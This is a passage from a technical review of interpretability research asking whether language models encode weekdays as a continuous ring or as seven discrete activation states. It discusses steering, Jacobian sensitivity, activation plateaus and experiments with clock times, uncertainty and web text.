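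The controls make it unlikely that the output stage alone produces the steps. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday logits contribute substantially to the pattern but don't fully explain it, which seems fair. However, the controls can't distinguish seven states in layer 2 from a continuous position in layer 2 that the next layers round to the nearest day. Both would produce steps in unrelated logits, and in both cases the steps would remain with the mask applied.

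### Words as cells in a continuous space

A broader argument for continuity is that a model has only finitely many tokens, so discrete outputs may just be a rounded form of continuously varying activations. Mabrok develops this idea into a mathematical theory.

The theory starts from the hypothesis that the activations in each layer lie on a smooth, connected surface with few dimensions. Each token then has a cell, the part of the last layer's surface where its logit is highest. Selecting the top token replaces a position on the surface with the name of its cell, as rounding replaces 2.4 with 2. The seven-wedge map of top answers in Mistral 7B looks like a picture of such cells, although it came from edits to an early layer.

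Near a border between cells, the two highest logits are almost equal. Mabrok calls their difference the margin and defines the "expressibility gap" as the part of the surface where the margin is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. One theorem states that, under certain smoothness conditions, the size of this region is proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Another gives a lower limit on how much any vocabulary must lose:

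$$D \ge c_k\,\nu_{\min}\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{M})}{N}\right)^{2/k}$$

Here $D$ is the average squared distance between an activation and the token that replaces it, $N$ is the number of tokens, $k$ is the dimension of the surface $\mathcal{M}$, and $c_k$ is a constant that depends only on $k$. $\nu_{\min}$ is a lower bound on how densely ordinary text fills the surface. When $k = 50$, halving the limit would require $2^{25}$ (about 33 million) times as many tokens.

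Neither theorem shows that a continuum exists, because the theory assumes one. The hypothesis requires only that activations lie on a smooth surface, and seven separate points on a ring meet that requirement. The lower limit on $D$ also requires $\nu_{\min}$ to be greater than zero, so text must reach every part of the surface, including the arcs between the days. Gupta and colleagues dispute this occupancy claim. If the arcs are empty, $\nu_{\min}$ is zero and the theorem guarantees only that $D$ isn't negative, so giving seven states seven names need not lose anything.

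Mabrok tested the prediction about margins on Wikipedia text, using six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For small $\varepsilon$, the share of positions with a margin below $\varepsilon$ should grow in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which gives a slope of 1 on a log-log plot. The measured slopes were between 0.87 and 1.12.

This matches the theory but is a weak test of it. Whenever margins are spread smoothly down to zero, the share of margins below a small threshold is roughly proportional to the threshold, however the activations are arranged. Seven noisy clusters with a few points near each border would also pass. The test also counts positions in text, whereas the theorem concerns the volume of a surface, and the two measures agree only if activations from the text cover that surface fairly evenly.

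Between 40% and 51% of positions had a margin below 0.5, so the top token was less than 1.65 times as probable as the runner-up. Mabrok interprets these positions as meanings that fall between the cells of the vocabulary. Some may be, but many sentences can continue with any of several words, so similar probabilities for "the" and "a" do not necessarily indicate a meaning between them.

Mabrok describes several ways the hypothesis could fail. For example, activations might form disconnected clusters, as Gupta and colleagues describe for the weekdays. Another warning applies to the illustration with a gain of 20. When one token has nearly all the probability, distances measured through the output shrink towards zero, even between activations that differ in meaning. A flat step in the output may therefore hide differences that the activations still contain.

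According to the theory, if a model's activations form a continuum, a finite vocabulary has to divide it into cells. Discrete answers therefore don't rule out a continuum, but showing that the activations form one requires other evidence.

### What each pattern leaves open

The table lists explanations that remain after a sweep around the weekday ring. "Rounding" means that later layers move a continuous position towards the nearest day.

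| Pattern | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| The top token switches once on each arc | A continuous ring or seven states |
| The probabilities change in steps | A continuous ring with a high output gain, rounding, or seven states |
| The probabilities change smoothly | A continuous ring, or seven states with a nearly linear output stage and a low gain |
| The raw logits of unrelated tokens change in seven steps | Rounding, seven states, or in part an uneven spline |
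| A later activation changes in steps, relative to the size of the edit | Rounding or seven states |
| A later activation changes smoothly | A continuous ring, or seven states with too few layers in between to alter the edit |

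## Measuring how sensitive the network is between weekdays

When a later activation changes in steps, even relative to the size of the edit, the cause is inside the network rather than in its output stage. Gupta and colleagues studied this unevenness at a finer scale by calculating how strongly Llama-3.1-8B responds to a tiny change at each point on and around the weekday ring. They concluded that only the points for the seven days resemble activations the model normally produces. This conclusion rests on both their measurements and a premise from earlier research that networks largely ignore small changes to the activations that real text produces.

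### A derivative at each point

Let $x$ be the activation at the weekday token after layer 2, and let $y$ be the activation at the full stop after layer 28. Each is a list of 4,096 numbers. The Jacobian is the matrix of all the partial derivatives of $y$ with respect to $x$:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Adding a tiny vector $\delta$ to $x$ changes $y$ by approximately $J\delta$. For a unit vector $v$, $\|Jv\|$ is the gain in that direction, meaning how far $y$ moves per unit of movement in $x$.

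Gupta and colleagues calculated the gain along the ring, along the radius, and in a random direction at right angles to the space that the seven centroids span. They also estimated the Frobenius norm, which combines all directions:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}$$

The average of $\|Jv\|^2$ over random unit vectors $v$ in $d$ dimensions is $\|J\|_F^2/d$, so with 4,096 dimensions the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is 64 times the root-mean-square gain. The norm weights all directions equally, including those unrelated to weekdays.

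A full Jacobian has almost 17 million entries, so calculating one at thousands of points would be slow. Hutchinson's estimator gets the norm without them. It uses random vectors $z$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jz\|^2 = \sum_{j,k} (J^\top J)_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k] = \sum_j (J^\top J)_{jj} = \|J\|_F^2$$

Averaging $\|Jz\|^2$ over random vectors $z$ estimates the squared norm. Automatic differentiation computes $Jz$ directly, which also avoids the rounding errors that can distort measurements from steering in small steps. Those errors arise because the change from one step to the next is a small difference between two large, nearly equal activations.

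They evaluated the Jacobian on a grid that covers the ring and the area around it. If $\mu$ is the centre of the ring and $\sigma(u)$ is the point on the spline at coordinate $u$, the grid points are

$$p(u, r) = \mu + r\,(\sigma(u) - \mu)$$

The grid has 56 coordinates around the ring, eight per day, and 17 radii from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1. A radius of 1 is the ring itself. They repeated this for 70 prompts, made by putting each of the seven days into each of ten sentences.

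The resulting map has seven minima of the norm, one at each weekday. The areas of low sensitivity extend outwards from the days past the ring, forming seven spokes with more sensitive areas between them. This suggests that the network distinguishes the days mainly by angle, as the map of top answers in Mistral 7B also suggested. It also shows that the minima do not depend on following the ring exactly.

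### A large effect along the ring and a small one overall

For each type of gain, Gupta and colleagues compared the network's sensitivity at points on the ring between weekdays with its sensitivity at the weekdays. A ratio of 1 would mean the two are equal.

| Model and prompts | Along the ring | Along the radius | Random direction | Overall norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentences | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
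| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic questions | 3.56 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Mistral-7B, sentences | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL, sentences | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The overall effect is small. In Llama the norm is 12% higher between the days than at them, and in GPT-2 XL it is 1% higher. These ratios are a better guide to the size of the effect than a heat map, which can make even a narrow range of values look like seven distinct spokes.

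The norm can be this flat because the direction along the ring is only one of 4,096. If every gain were 1 at a day, and only the gain along the ring rose to 3.71, the norm would rise by less than 0.2%. So most of Llama's 12% probably comes from other directions, unless movement along the ring is far more effective than movement in an average direction even at a day. The 9% rise in a random direction also suggests this. On the arcs, the network seems to respond slightly more to any change, and much more to a change towards the next day.

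The ratios along the ring mostly reflect the same steps in later activations that steering already showed. The overall norm provides more new information because it includes directions unrelated to the day. Gupta and colleagues also use this norm to judge which points look like activations from real text.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in the interim report *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length constant. For activations from web text, the model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This is an activation plateau, a region of activation space where small changes have little effect downstream. Random vectors drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau around them.

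This 40° is an angle at the origin of activation space, while the 51.4° between neighbouring weekdays is an angle at the centre of the ring. The two angles are not comparable, so the result does not show whether the arc between Monday and Tuesday lies inside a single plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what happens between two real activations. They took the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last tokens of two prompts, after the first layer, and moved from one to the other in a straight line. If $F$ stands for the rest of the network up to its last layer, the distance the result has moved is

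$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

They measured it at 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, each ten word pieces long. The models were from the OLMo and Qwen2 families and had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In trained models, the typical curve was flat near $A$, jumped in the middle and was flat again near $B$. The curve was nearly straight in networks with random weights, and the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Janiak and colleagues call the areas around $A$ and $B$ stable regions.

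The change with training means that the architecture alone doesn't produce the plateaus. The effect of size may help explain the weak result in GPT-2 XL, which is much smaller than the Llama and Mistral models in the table, although it differs from them in other ways too.

Not every pair of words has a border between them. In Qwen2-0.5B, the path between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight curve, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as two similar prompts sharing one region. That interpretation requires the total change to be small, but the curve doesn't show this because it plots the change as a fraction of the total. Two sentences that differ only in "Monday" and "Tuesday" are also very similar, yet Llama responds unevenly to moving between them. It might separate days more sharply than it separates similar nouns. But larger Qwen2 models showed less of a difference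 between similar and dissimilar prompts, so a model of Llama's size might also have a border between "mist" and "dust".

### Where the plateaus come from

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They varied the layer where they changed the activation and the layer where they read the result. The plateaus were flatter and the border was sharper when more layers lay between the two. For the same number of layers, earlier layers sharpened the border somewhat more than later ones.

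They then tested the parts of a layer separately. They replaced the output of each attention block with its average over the whole path, so that it could no longer vary with position. This had little effect on the curves. When they did the same to the feed-forward blocks, the plateaus disappeared. Plateaus survived in a version of the model without layer normalisation, which rescales activations. However, that version was made by further training an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so it may have kept plateaus that normalisation had helped to create.

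In the feed-forward blocks, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian spiked clearly at the border between two plateaus. Gupta and colleagues cite this work for the claim that the network has low sensitivity at activations typical of real text and high sensitivity at untypical ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim are more cautious, and mention only as a possibility that the spikes mark points outside the region that training data occupies. They also suggest that the gain along the path might describe the change better than the norm of the whole matrix, which fits the large difference between the two in the weekday results.

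### How small pulls add up over depth

A network can build steps gradually, without any layer that sorts activations into seven categories. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), which computes Jacobians for single layers of Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, writes the Jacobian of layer $\ell$ as

$$J_\ell = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $f_\ell$ is what the layer adds to the activation $h_\ell$. When a change passes through several layers at one token position, the chain rule multiplies their Jacobians. A slight difference in each layer can therefore grow large over many layers.

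The following example shows how this could happen on the ring. It describes an invented network, not Llama. Let a position $x$ run along the ring with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1 and so on, and let each layer pull it slightly towards the nearest whole number:

$$x \;\to\; x - \frac{c}{2\pi}\sin(2\pi x)$$

The derivative of this step is $1 - c\cos(2\pi x)$. At a whole number it equals $1 - c$, so each layer shrinks small differences. Halfway between two days it equals $1 + c$, so each layer enlarges them. The sine is zero at both of these positions, so they stay where they are from layer to layer, and the same factor applies every time. Between layer 2 and layer 28 there are 26 such steps. The sensitivity halfway between the days, divided by the sensitivity at the days, is then

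$$\left(\frac{1+c}{1-c}\right)^{26}$$

With $c = 0.025$, this contrast is about 3.7, the value Gupta and colleagues measured along the ring in Llama. At this $c$, no layer moves a position by more than 0.4% of the distance between two days. Doubling $c$ to 0.05 raises the contrast to 13.5. The same formula would give a $c$ of about 0.037 for Mistral and less than 0.004 for GPT-2 XL, where 40 layers separate the edit from the reading.

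The example also shows how much of an intermediate position survives:

| $c$ | Contrast after 26 layers | Final position if it starts at 0.25 | Final position if it starts at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 3.7 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.13 | about 900 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At a contrast of 3.7, a point that starts at 0.25, a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, ends up at 0.15. It has moved towards Monday, but it is still easy to tell apart from Monday and from a point that started at 0.40. The contrast would have to be in the hundreds for rounding to erase the position. So if Llama behaved like this, its later layers would still hold a graded but distorted position.

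The real network may round more than this comparison suggests. An edit along the ring can also change features unrelated to the day, and the response to those would add to the gain everywhere, bringing the ratio closer to 1. The measured path also runs from one token to another through attention, which the example leaves out. But a ratio of 3.71 alone is not evidence that the network has only seven positions.

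### Error correction in particular directions

One theory of why plateaus exist is based on superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. An active feature therefore adds a little unwanted activity along the directions of many others. To compute reliably, the network would have to suppress this interference while still responding to real features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this theory's prediction that networks are more sensitive along the direction of a single feature than along a mixture of two.

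They obtained candidate directions by contrasting prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their 33 concepts included gender, wealth, sentiment and several natural and programming languages. In layer 2, they rotated activations from 30 short web texts towards each direction and recorded the smallest angle at which an activation near the end of the network had moved by more than a chosen threshold. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are these angles for two single directions, and $\alpha$ is the angle for a mixture with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, they fitted the exponent $p$ in

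$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, only the overall size of the change matters after each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. If $p$ is larger than 2, a change that combines directions has to be larger than a change along a single direction before the plateau ends.

In Gemma-2-9B, 318 pairs of concept directions averaged 2.42, compared with 2.03 for random directions. A stricter control averaged 2.05. It used differences between randomly paired activations, which have the same general statistics as the concept directions but no shared meaning. This control matters because Heimersheim and Mendel found that directions between real activations are unusually sensitive, and Heimersheim later came to think that baseline effects may explain much of that result. Across six models and many variations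 of the method, the average for concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

The result is consistent, but the effect is modest. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go further by a factor of

$$2^{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{p}}$$

which is 1.06 when $p = 2.42$. The network therefore tolerates about 6% more of a mixture than of a single concept. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to 12% to 15%. It fell towards 2 as they tilted the directions away from the true features, so imperfect directions could be hiding a stronger effect in language models.

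The kinds of concept in this experiment matter for the weekdays as much as the exponent does. Wealth and sentiment vary by degree, yet moving an activation towards either one had little effect at first. A flat stretch around an activation can therefore occur along the direction of a graded concept, so finding one around Monday is not enough to conclude that the days are separate states. The experiment doesn't show how a model responds between two degrees of wealth, because the activations came from unrelated text.

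### Low sensitivity and real states

The argument of Gupta and colleagues requires sensitivity to separate activations that occur in real text from those that do not. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested this more directly in models including Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved activations around circles that pass through a chosen activation $a$:

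$$\gamma(\theta) = \|a\|\,(\hat{a}\cos\theta + v\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is $a$ scaled to length 1, and $v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. They passed every point of the circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output changed with $\theta$.

Natural activations lay in basins, where the result moves slowly. So did synthetic activations, whether they were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones or made by shuffling each coordinate between natural ones. The speed at a single activation did not distinguish natural from synthetic. Low sensitivity is therefore not a reliable sign of a real state, because a point can have low sensitivity without ever occurring in text.

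*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives the premise more support. They built synthetic activations from the directions of a sparse autoencoder and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. The two results need not conflict, since they concern different models and different synthetic activations, and a plateau describes a whole neighbourhood while the speed is measured at one point. Together they suggest that the answer depends on how the synthetic activation was made. Neither study tested points on a spline through seven centroids, which are a third kind of synthetic activation.

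Finlayson and colleagues got a much clearer result with circles through two activations. Over several layers, a barrier of high speed separated two natural activations, while two synthetic ones generally shared a single basin. They used barrier height to classify 128 natural and 128 synthetic pairs. The probability that a randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair was between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation.

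The weekday measurements fit this finding well. Sensitivity along the ring rises between each pair of days, as one would expect if each day had its own basin. This rise is better evidence for separate states than the low norm at the days alone, but it doesn't show that the barrier is empty. Finlayson and colleagues took their activations from random places in random documents. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, which might lie on a manifold. A phrase like "late on Monday" would produce that kind of activation.

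The basins also affect steering. When Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, they adjusted the strength for each activation so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text, 6.6% of the most probable next tokens were clearly not Chinese, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength. On the weekday ring, the equivalent would be to steer to a day rather than to a point between days. That could be better even if the points between days meant something.

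### Other explanations for the seven minima

A network could be insensitive around the days because training makes it robust to small shifts in its activations. "Monday" occurs in many contexts, each of which shifts its activation a little, and in most of them the model should treat the day the same way. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report similarly argues that plateaus follow from correct behaviour and linear features, without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also list learned robustness as an alternative to error correction.

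On this explanation, the minima still indicate which activations were common in training, since the model would learn to be robust around those. But rare activations can still be meaningful. Text mentions "Monday" far more often than the last hour of Monday, so a model could be less robust on the arc even if it represented late Monday there. The 12% difference in the overall norm seems compatible with activations on the arc being less common in training.

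The higher sensitivity between weekdays could also come from a poorly fitted spline. The spline is fitted only to the seven centroids, and a real curve through the days might pass between them through some of the thousands of dimensions that the centroids don't span. The midpoint of the fitted arc would then lie off the real curve and could be more sensitive for that reason. The grid can't rule this out because it varies only the angle and the radius. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that it would itself be a reason to distrust fitted manifolds. That is a good reply to anyone who steers along the spline, but the model might still have a continuous representation somewhere else. One could search for a path from Monday to Tuesday along which the sensitivity stays low. If such a path existed and later layers treated its points as intermediate values, the ring would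 be continuous and the spline would be a bad fit to it.

The comparison also gives the days a small built-in advantage. At Monday's coordinate, the edit leaves the ten Monday prompts unchanged, so their activations are natural, while every activation on an arc has been edited. Only a seventh of the prompts are unedited at each day, so this probably explains little of the effect, but it would be easy to check by leaving them out.

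The last alternative explanation is that the minima reflect the vocabulary. All seven day names are single tokens in the three models, so the minima might only mark seven separate words. This objection applies to any test in layer 2.

Separate tokens do not always produce strong steps, though. "Mist" and "dust" are separate words, and the path between them was almost even in a small model. GPT-2 XL has the same seven single-token names as Llama, yet its contrast along the ring is only 1.34. The larger models must have learned something that adds to the effect of the vocabulary.

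Repeating the measurement with words for a graded quantity, such as "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot", would help to show whether the seven minima arise because weekdays are discrete or because each weekday has its own word. If the sensitivity again had a minimum at every word, the method would be detecting words, and the seven minima would not be evidence that weekdays in particular are discrete. If the sensitivity stayed level from "cold" to "hot" in the same model and layer, vocabulary would be a much less likely explanation for the weekday minima.

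## Looking for natural text that falls between weekdays

The sensitivity minima suggest that ordinary text rarely puts an activation on an arc. A more direct test is to look for text that does. Candidates include text about a time of day, such as late on Monday, and text that expresses doubt between two days. Researchers can also collect thousands of sentences from the web and check where their activations fall. One convincing example would show that text can reach the arcs, but a failed search rules out only the kinds of text tried.

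### Early and late

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B fourteen phrases, made by putting "very early on" or "very late on" before each day of the week. They plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the first two principal components of the activations for the plain day names. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before it, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They conclude that the model can map intermediate quantities to their expected places on the circle.

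These shifts are in the direction a continuous ring predicts, which is probably not a coincidence. But the published result is only two plots, with no measurement of how far the days moved and no comparison with phrases unrelated to time. The plots also show only the plane of the ring. If "very late" moved an activation slightly within that plane and much farther outside it, the plots would show only the slight movement.

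The word "late" could also shift the activation slightly towards Tuesday just because text about late Monday probably mentions Tuesday more often than text about Monday morning does.

### Twenty-two hours

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with more times of day and controls. They filled the template "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and read the activation at the weekday token. The time comes before the day, so attention can carry information about the time to the weekday token.

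The hour and the day turned out to occupy largely separate directions. The first principal component explained 19.5% of the variance, nearly all of it due to the hour. The second and third explained 13.5% and 11.5%, mostly due to the day, and the ring lies in their plane. (They report fitting the components to 210 prompts, although 22 hours and seven days make only 154, so the set may have included other expressions of time.)

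They give two further figures for this separation, and both are less informative than they look. The first is that 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lies outside the weekday plane. Suppose that 11 p.m. rotated every day by a small angle $\delta$ around a ring of radius $r$. The day at angle $\theta_j$ would move by approximately

$$r\delta\,(-\sin\theta_j,\; \cos\theta_j)$$

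For seven evenly spaced days, these shifts add up to zero. The average for 11 p.m. presumably covers all seven days, so it would stay at the centre of the ring however far the individual days had rotated. The 99.8% therefore rules out a shift within the plane that all the days share, but not a movement around the ring.

The second figure is that 96% of the variance within the plane lies between days, which leaves 4% for everything else, including the hour. Now suppose that the hours of each day did fill its seventh of a perfect circle evenly. The share between days would then be

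$$\left(\frac{\sin(\pi/7)}{\pi/7}\right)^2 \approx 0.93$$

A completely filled ring would give 93%, so 96% is hardly evidence that the arcs are empty.

The angles are much better evidence. Gupta and colleagues measured how far each time expression moved a day's activation around the ring from that day's centroid, then averaged the shift over the seven days. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest average shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If one step around the ring represented 24 hours, 6.3° would represent about three hours, whereas an hour close to midnight is nearly twelve hours from the middle of its day. The clock times therefore cover at most about a quarter of the ring.

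The shifts could still be a compressed code for the hour, since they go in the right direction. To check this, Gupta and colleagues tried other two-token phrases, including "early evening" and "late evening" as well as descriptions of weather and mood such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty". The phrases unrelated to time shifted the days about as far as the phrases about time.

This control weakens the argument for continuity but does not defeat it. There is no particular reason for a rainy day to lie closer to Tuesday than to Sunday, whereas the hours moved the representations of the days in clock order. Only steering can show whether the model uses that order.

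### Moving the day and reading the hour

For this test, Gupta and colleagues used prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They started with 32 sentence openings and dropped those for which the model already strongly favoured one hour, since steering could hardly have changed its answer. Combining the remaining twelve with each of the seven days gave 84 prompts.

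A model can write the same hour in many ways, such as "7pm", "7 p.m." or "19:00", so they added up the probabilities of 625 written forms. They then took a circular mean of the hours. If $p_h$ is the probability of hour $h$, the predicted hour is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{24}{2\pi}\,\arg\sum_{h} p_h\, e^{2\pi i h/24}$$

where $\arg$ is the angle of a complex number. This treats the hours as points on a clock face, so 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. average to midnight instead of noon.

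They edited the weekday token in each layer from 2 to 28, with a new ring fitted to each layer, and compared three edits:

- a move along the ring, up to halfway towards the next or previous day
- a move in the direction that separates late times from early ones, after removing the part of it that runs along the ring
- a move in a random direction at right angles to the ring

In every layer, the second and third edits were as long as the first. If the ring were a timeline, moving halfway to the next day would shift the time by twelve hours. This move changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, and the random move changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The move in the late–early direction shifted it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, and it did so for all twelve sentence openings.

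The late–early edit makes the null result on the ring convincing. Without it, the null result could mean that the prompts were insensitive to any edit of the weekday token, or that the edits were too small. The late–early edit was also not unusually large. The standard deviation along the clock-time component is about $\sqrt{19.5/25} \approx 0.88$ of the ring's radius, while halfway to the next day is about 0.45 of the radius. If the late–early direction is close to that component, real clock times routinely move activations further than this edit did.

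So Llama represents the time of day at the weekday token, but it reads the time from a direction off the ring. The arcs therefore don't seem to represent times between two days, at least in this model.

One gap in the test is that none of its prompts requires the model to combine the day with the hour. Tiblias and colleagues, who compare candidate shapes for the same activations, found that models rearrange their representation of a concept to suit the question. They kept the same context of several dates and changed only the ending, for instance from one that asks who did something first to "The only person born in spring is". They also use sentences such as "Lucy naps at 16:15" to treat clock times as a concept with its own shape, which is consistent with the separate direction that Gupta and colleagues found. A model might place 11 p.m. on Monday close to 1 a.m. on Tuesday only when it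 has to say which of two events came first. Asking that question and reading the activation at the end of the prompt would be a fairer test of whether the model represents the week as continuous.

### Doubt between two days

Even if the arcs do not represent time, they could represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording changed in five steps, from "always" for the first day and "never" for the second, through "sometimes" for both, to the reverse. They combined these five wordings with all 21 pairs of days, both orders of naming them and 32 sentence endings, which gave 6,720 prompts. They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed both days.

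The activation for a sentence evenly split between two days could land in at least three places. If the model represents doubt as an intermediate value on the ring, the activation should be in the middle of the arc between the days, as far from the centre as when the day is certain. If the activation is an average of those for the two days, it should be at the midpoint of the straight line between them, which is closer to the centre. Or the model could represent only one of the days, but more weakly. The activation would then lie on that day's spoke, the line from the centre of the ring through the day's centroid, at a reduced radius.

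For a perfect circle, the predicted radius is a fraction of its value when the sentence makes the day certain.

| Location of an even split | Steps from the nearer of the two days, for days one, two and three apart | Radius, for days one, two and three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the arc | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Midpoint of the straight line | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.90, 0.62, 0.22 |
| One day's spoke | 0, 0, 0 | below 1, with no set relation to distance |

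The observed radius was 21% to 27% smaller for even splits than for sentences where the day was certain. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the reference ring's radius. This counts against the arc, which predicts no reduction. The straight line also fits badly, because it predicts reductions of 10%, 38% and 78% for days one, two and three apart, a much wider range than the one observed.

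The angle from the nearest spoke barely changed. Gupta and colleagues report 0.19 and 0.22 steps for the two kinds of sentence, where one step is the distance between neighbouring days. How much this shows depends on which spokes they counted. If they took the nearest of all seven, the numbers mean little, because angles scattered evenly around the ring would average 0.25 steps. The measure would also fail completely for Monday and Wednesday, since the point halfway between them lies on Tuesday's spoke and would score zero. If they took the nearer of the two days in the sentence, the activations did stay close to those days, because the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday would score a full step.

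Their plots support the second interpretation. For days two or three apart, the activations form two clusters, each in line with one of the days in the sentence. The clusters move inwards as the wording becomes more balanced. When the wording favours the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations are in line with that day's spoke. They move outwards again as the stated confidence grows.

Five other sets of sentences gave the same pattern. They used either/or phrases, words such as "certainly" and "perhaps", other adverbs of frequency, odds such as "nine in ten", and percentages. This variety is useful because the main set describes irregular schedules more than doubt. Someone could know for certain that a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", whereas "ninety percent Monday, ten percent Tuesday" is closer to a statement of belief. The activations for odds and percentages were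 nearer to the centre than those for the other wordings, but they stayed in line with the spokes.

A position on Monday's spoke can indicate that the model is less sure of Monday, but not whether the alternative is Tuesday or Thursday. The model may not need to store the alternative at the full stop, because attention gives later tokens access to both day names. These results therefore show that the model doesn't encode a graded belief about the two days as a position on an arc at this token, but it may still have one. Gupta and colleagues did not steer along a spoke to test whether changing the radius changes the model's confidence, so the evidence linking them is only correlational.

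### How averaging can put a point on an arc

Suppose half of the evenly split sentences about Monday and Thursday land on Monday's spoke and half on Thursday's. Their average is the midpoint of the straight line between the two clusters, although no sentence landed there. For Monday and Tuesday, the average would look even more like an intermediate value, because the midpoint is at 0.90 of the clusters' radius, close to an arc between them.

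Neuroscientists know this error well. They usually average a neuron's activity over many repetitions of a task, and the average often rises gradually before an animal acts. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* points out that such a ramp could come from trials that each contain one sudden step, at a different time. If the steps are spread evenly over one second, for example, the average is a straight ramp. The study tried to classify individual trials, but about half fitted a ramp better and half fitted a step better. It favours ramps based on other evidence. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* makes the general point that averaging over trials suppresses whatever varies independently from one trial to the next.

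Gupta and colleagues avoided the error by sorting the activations into two groups, one for each day, and averaging each group separately. But this method would give two separate averages even if the activations formed one continuous cloud centred on the arc, because sorting them by the nearer day would cut the cloud in half. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averages would be about $0.8\sigma$ on either side of the middle. Evidence of two clusters therefore has to come from a gap between the individual activations, which the plots show for days two or three apart.

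For neighbouring days they do not show one. Gupta and colleagues write that the two spokes are then too close for the clusters to separate cleanly. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At a radius of 0.43, the spokes of neighbouring days are

$$2 \times 0.43 \times \sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.37$$

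ring radii apart. If the activations in each cluster vary by more than about 0.19 radii along the line between the spokes, the two clusters merge into one hump, with its peak halfway between the days. An arc that really did represent doubt would also produce a single hump there.

This is a serious limitation because only neighbouring days have no other day on the arc between them. The arc between Monday and Wednesday runs through Tuesday, so showing that doubt between those two days isn't represented there tells us little about the arc between Monday and Tuesday. The experiment looked for the two clusters only in a plane. Looking in all six dimensions that the centroids span might separate neighbouring days without new prompts.

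### Weekdays in web text

Gupta and colleagues also searched ordinary text, because testing particular phrases can miss a concept that nobody thought of. They took excerpts of exactly 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a day, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Removing overlaps and near-duplicates left 49,678 excerpts. They used 16,879 to find the plane of the ring in layer 28 and analysed the other 32,799, with no document contributing to both groups.

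The arcs between weekdays at first appeared to be full of activations. The activations for a given day had a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 ring radii from their average, while the averages of neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If this scatter were normal and equal in every direction, roughly a third of the activations would lie past the halfway line towards a neighbouring day.

This scatter could come from the text before the day moving all seven days in the same way, or from text that moves a day around the ring. To separate the two, Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of every excerpt, which differ only in the day at the end. Write the activation for context $c$ and day $d$ as

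$$a_{c,d} = m + t_c + s_d + e_{c,d}$$

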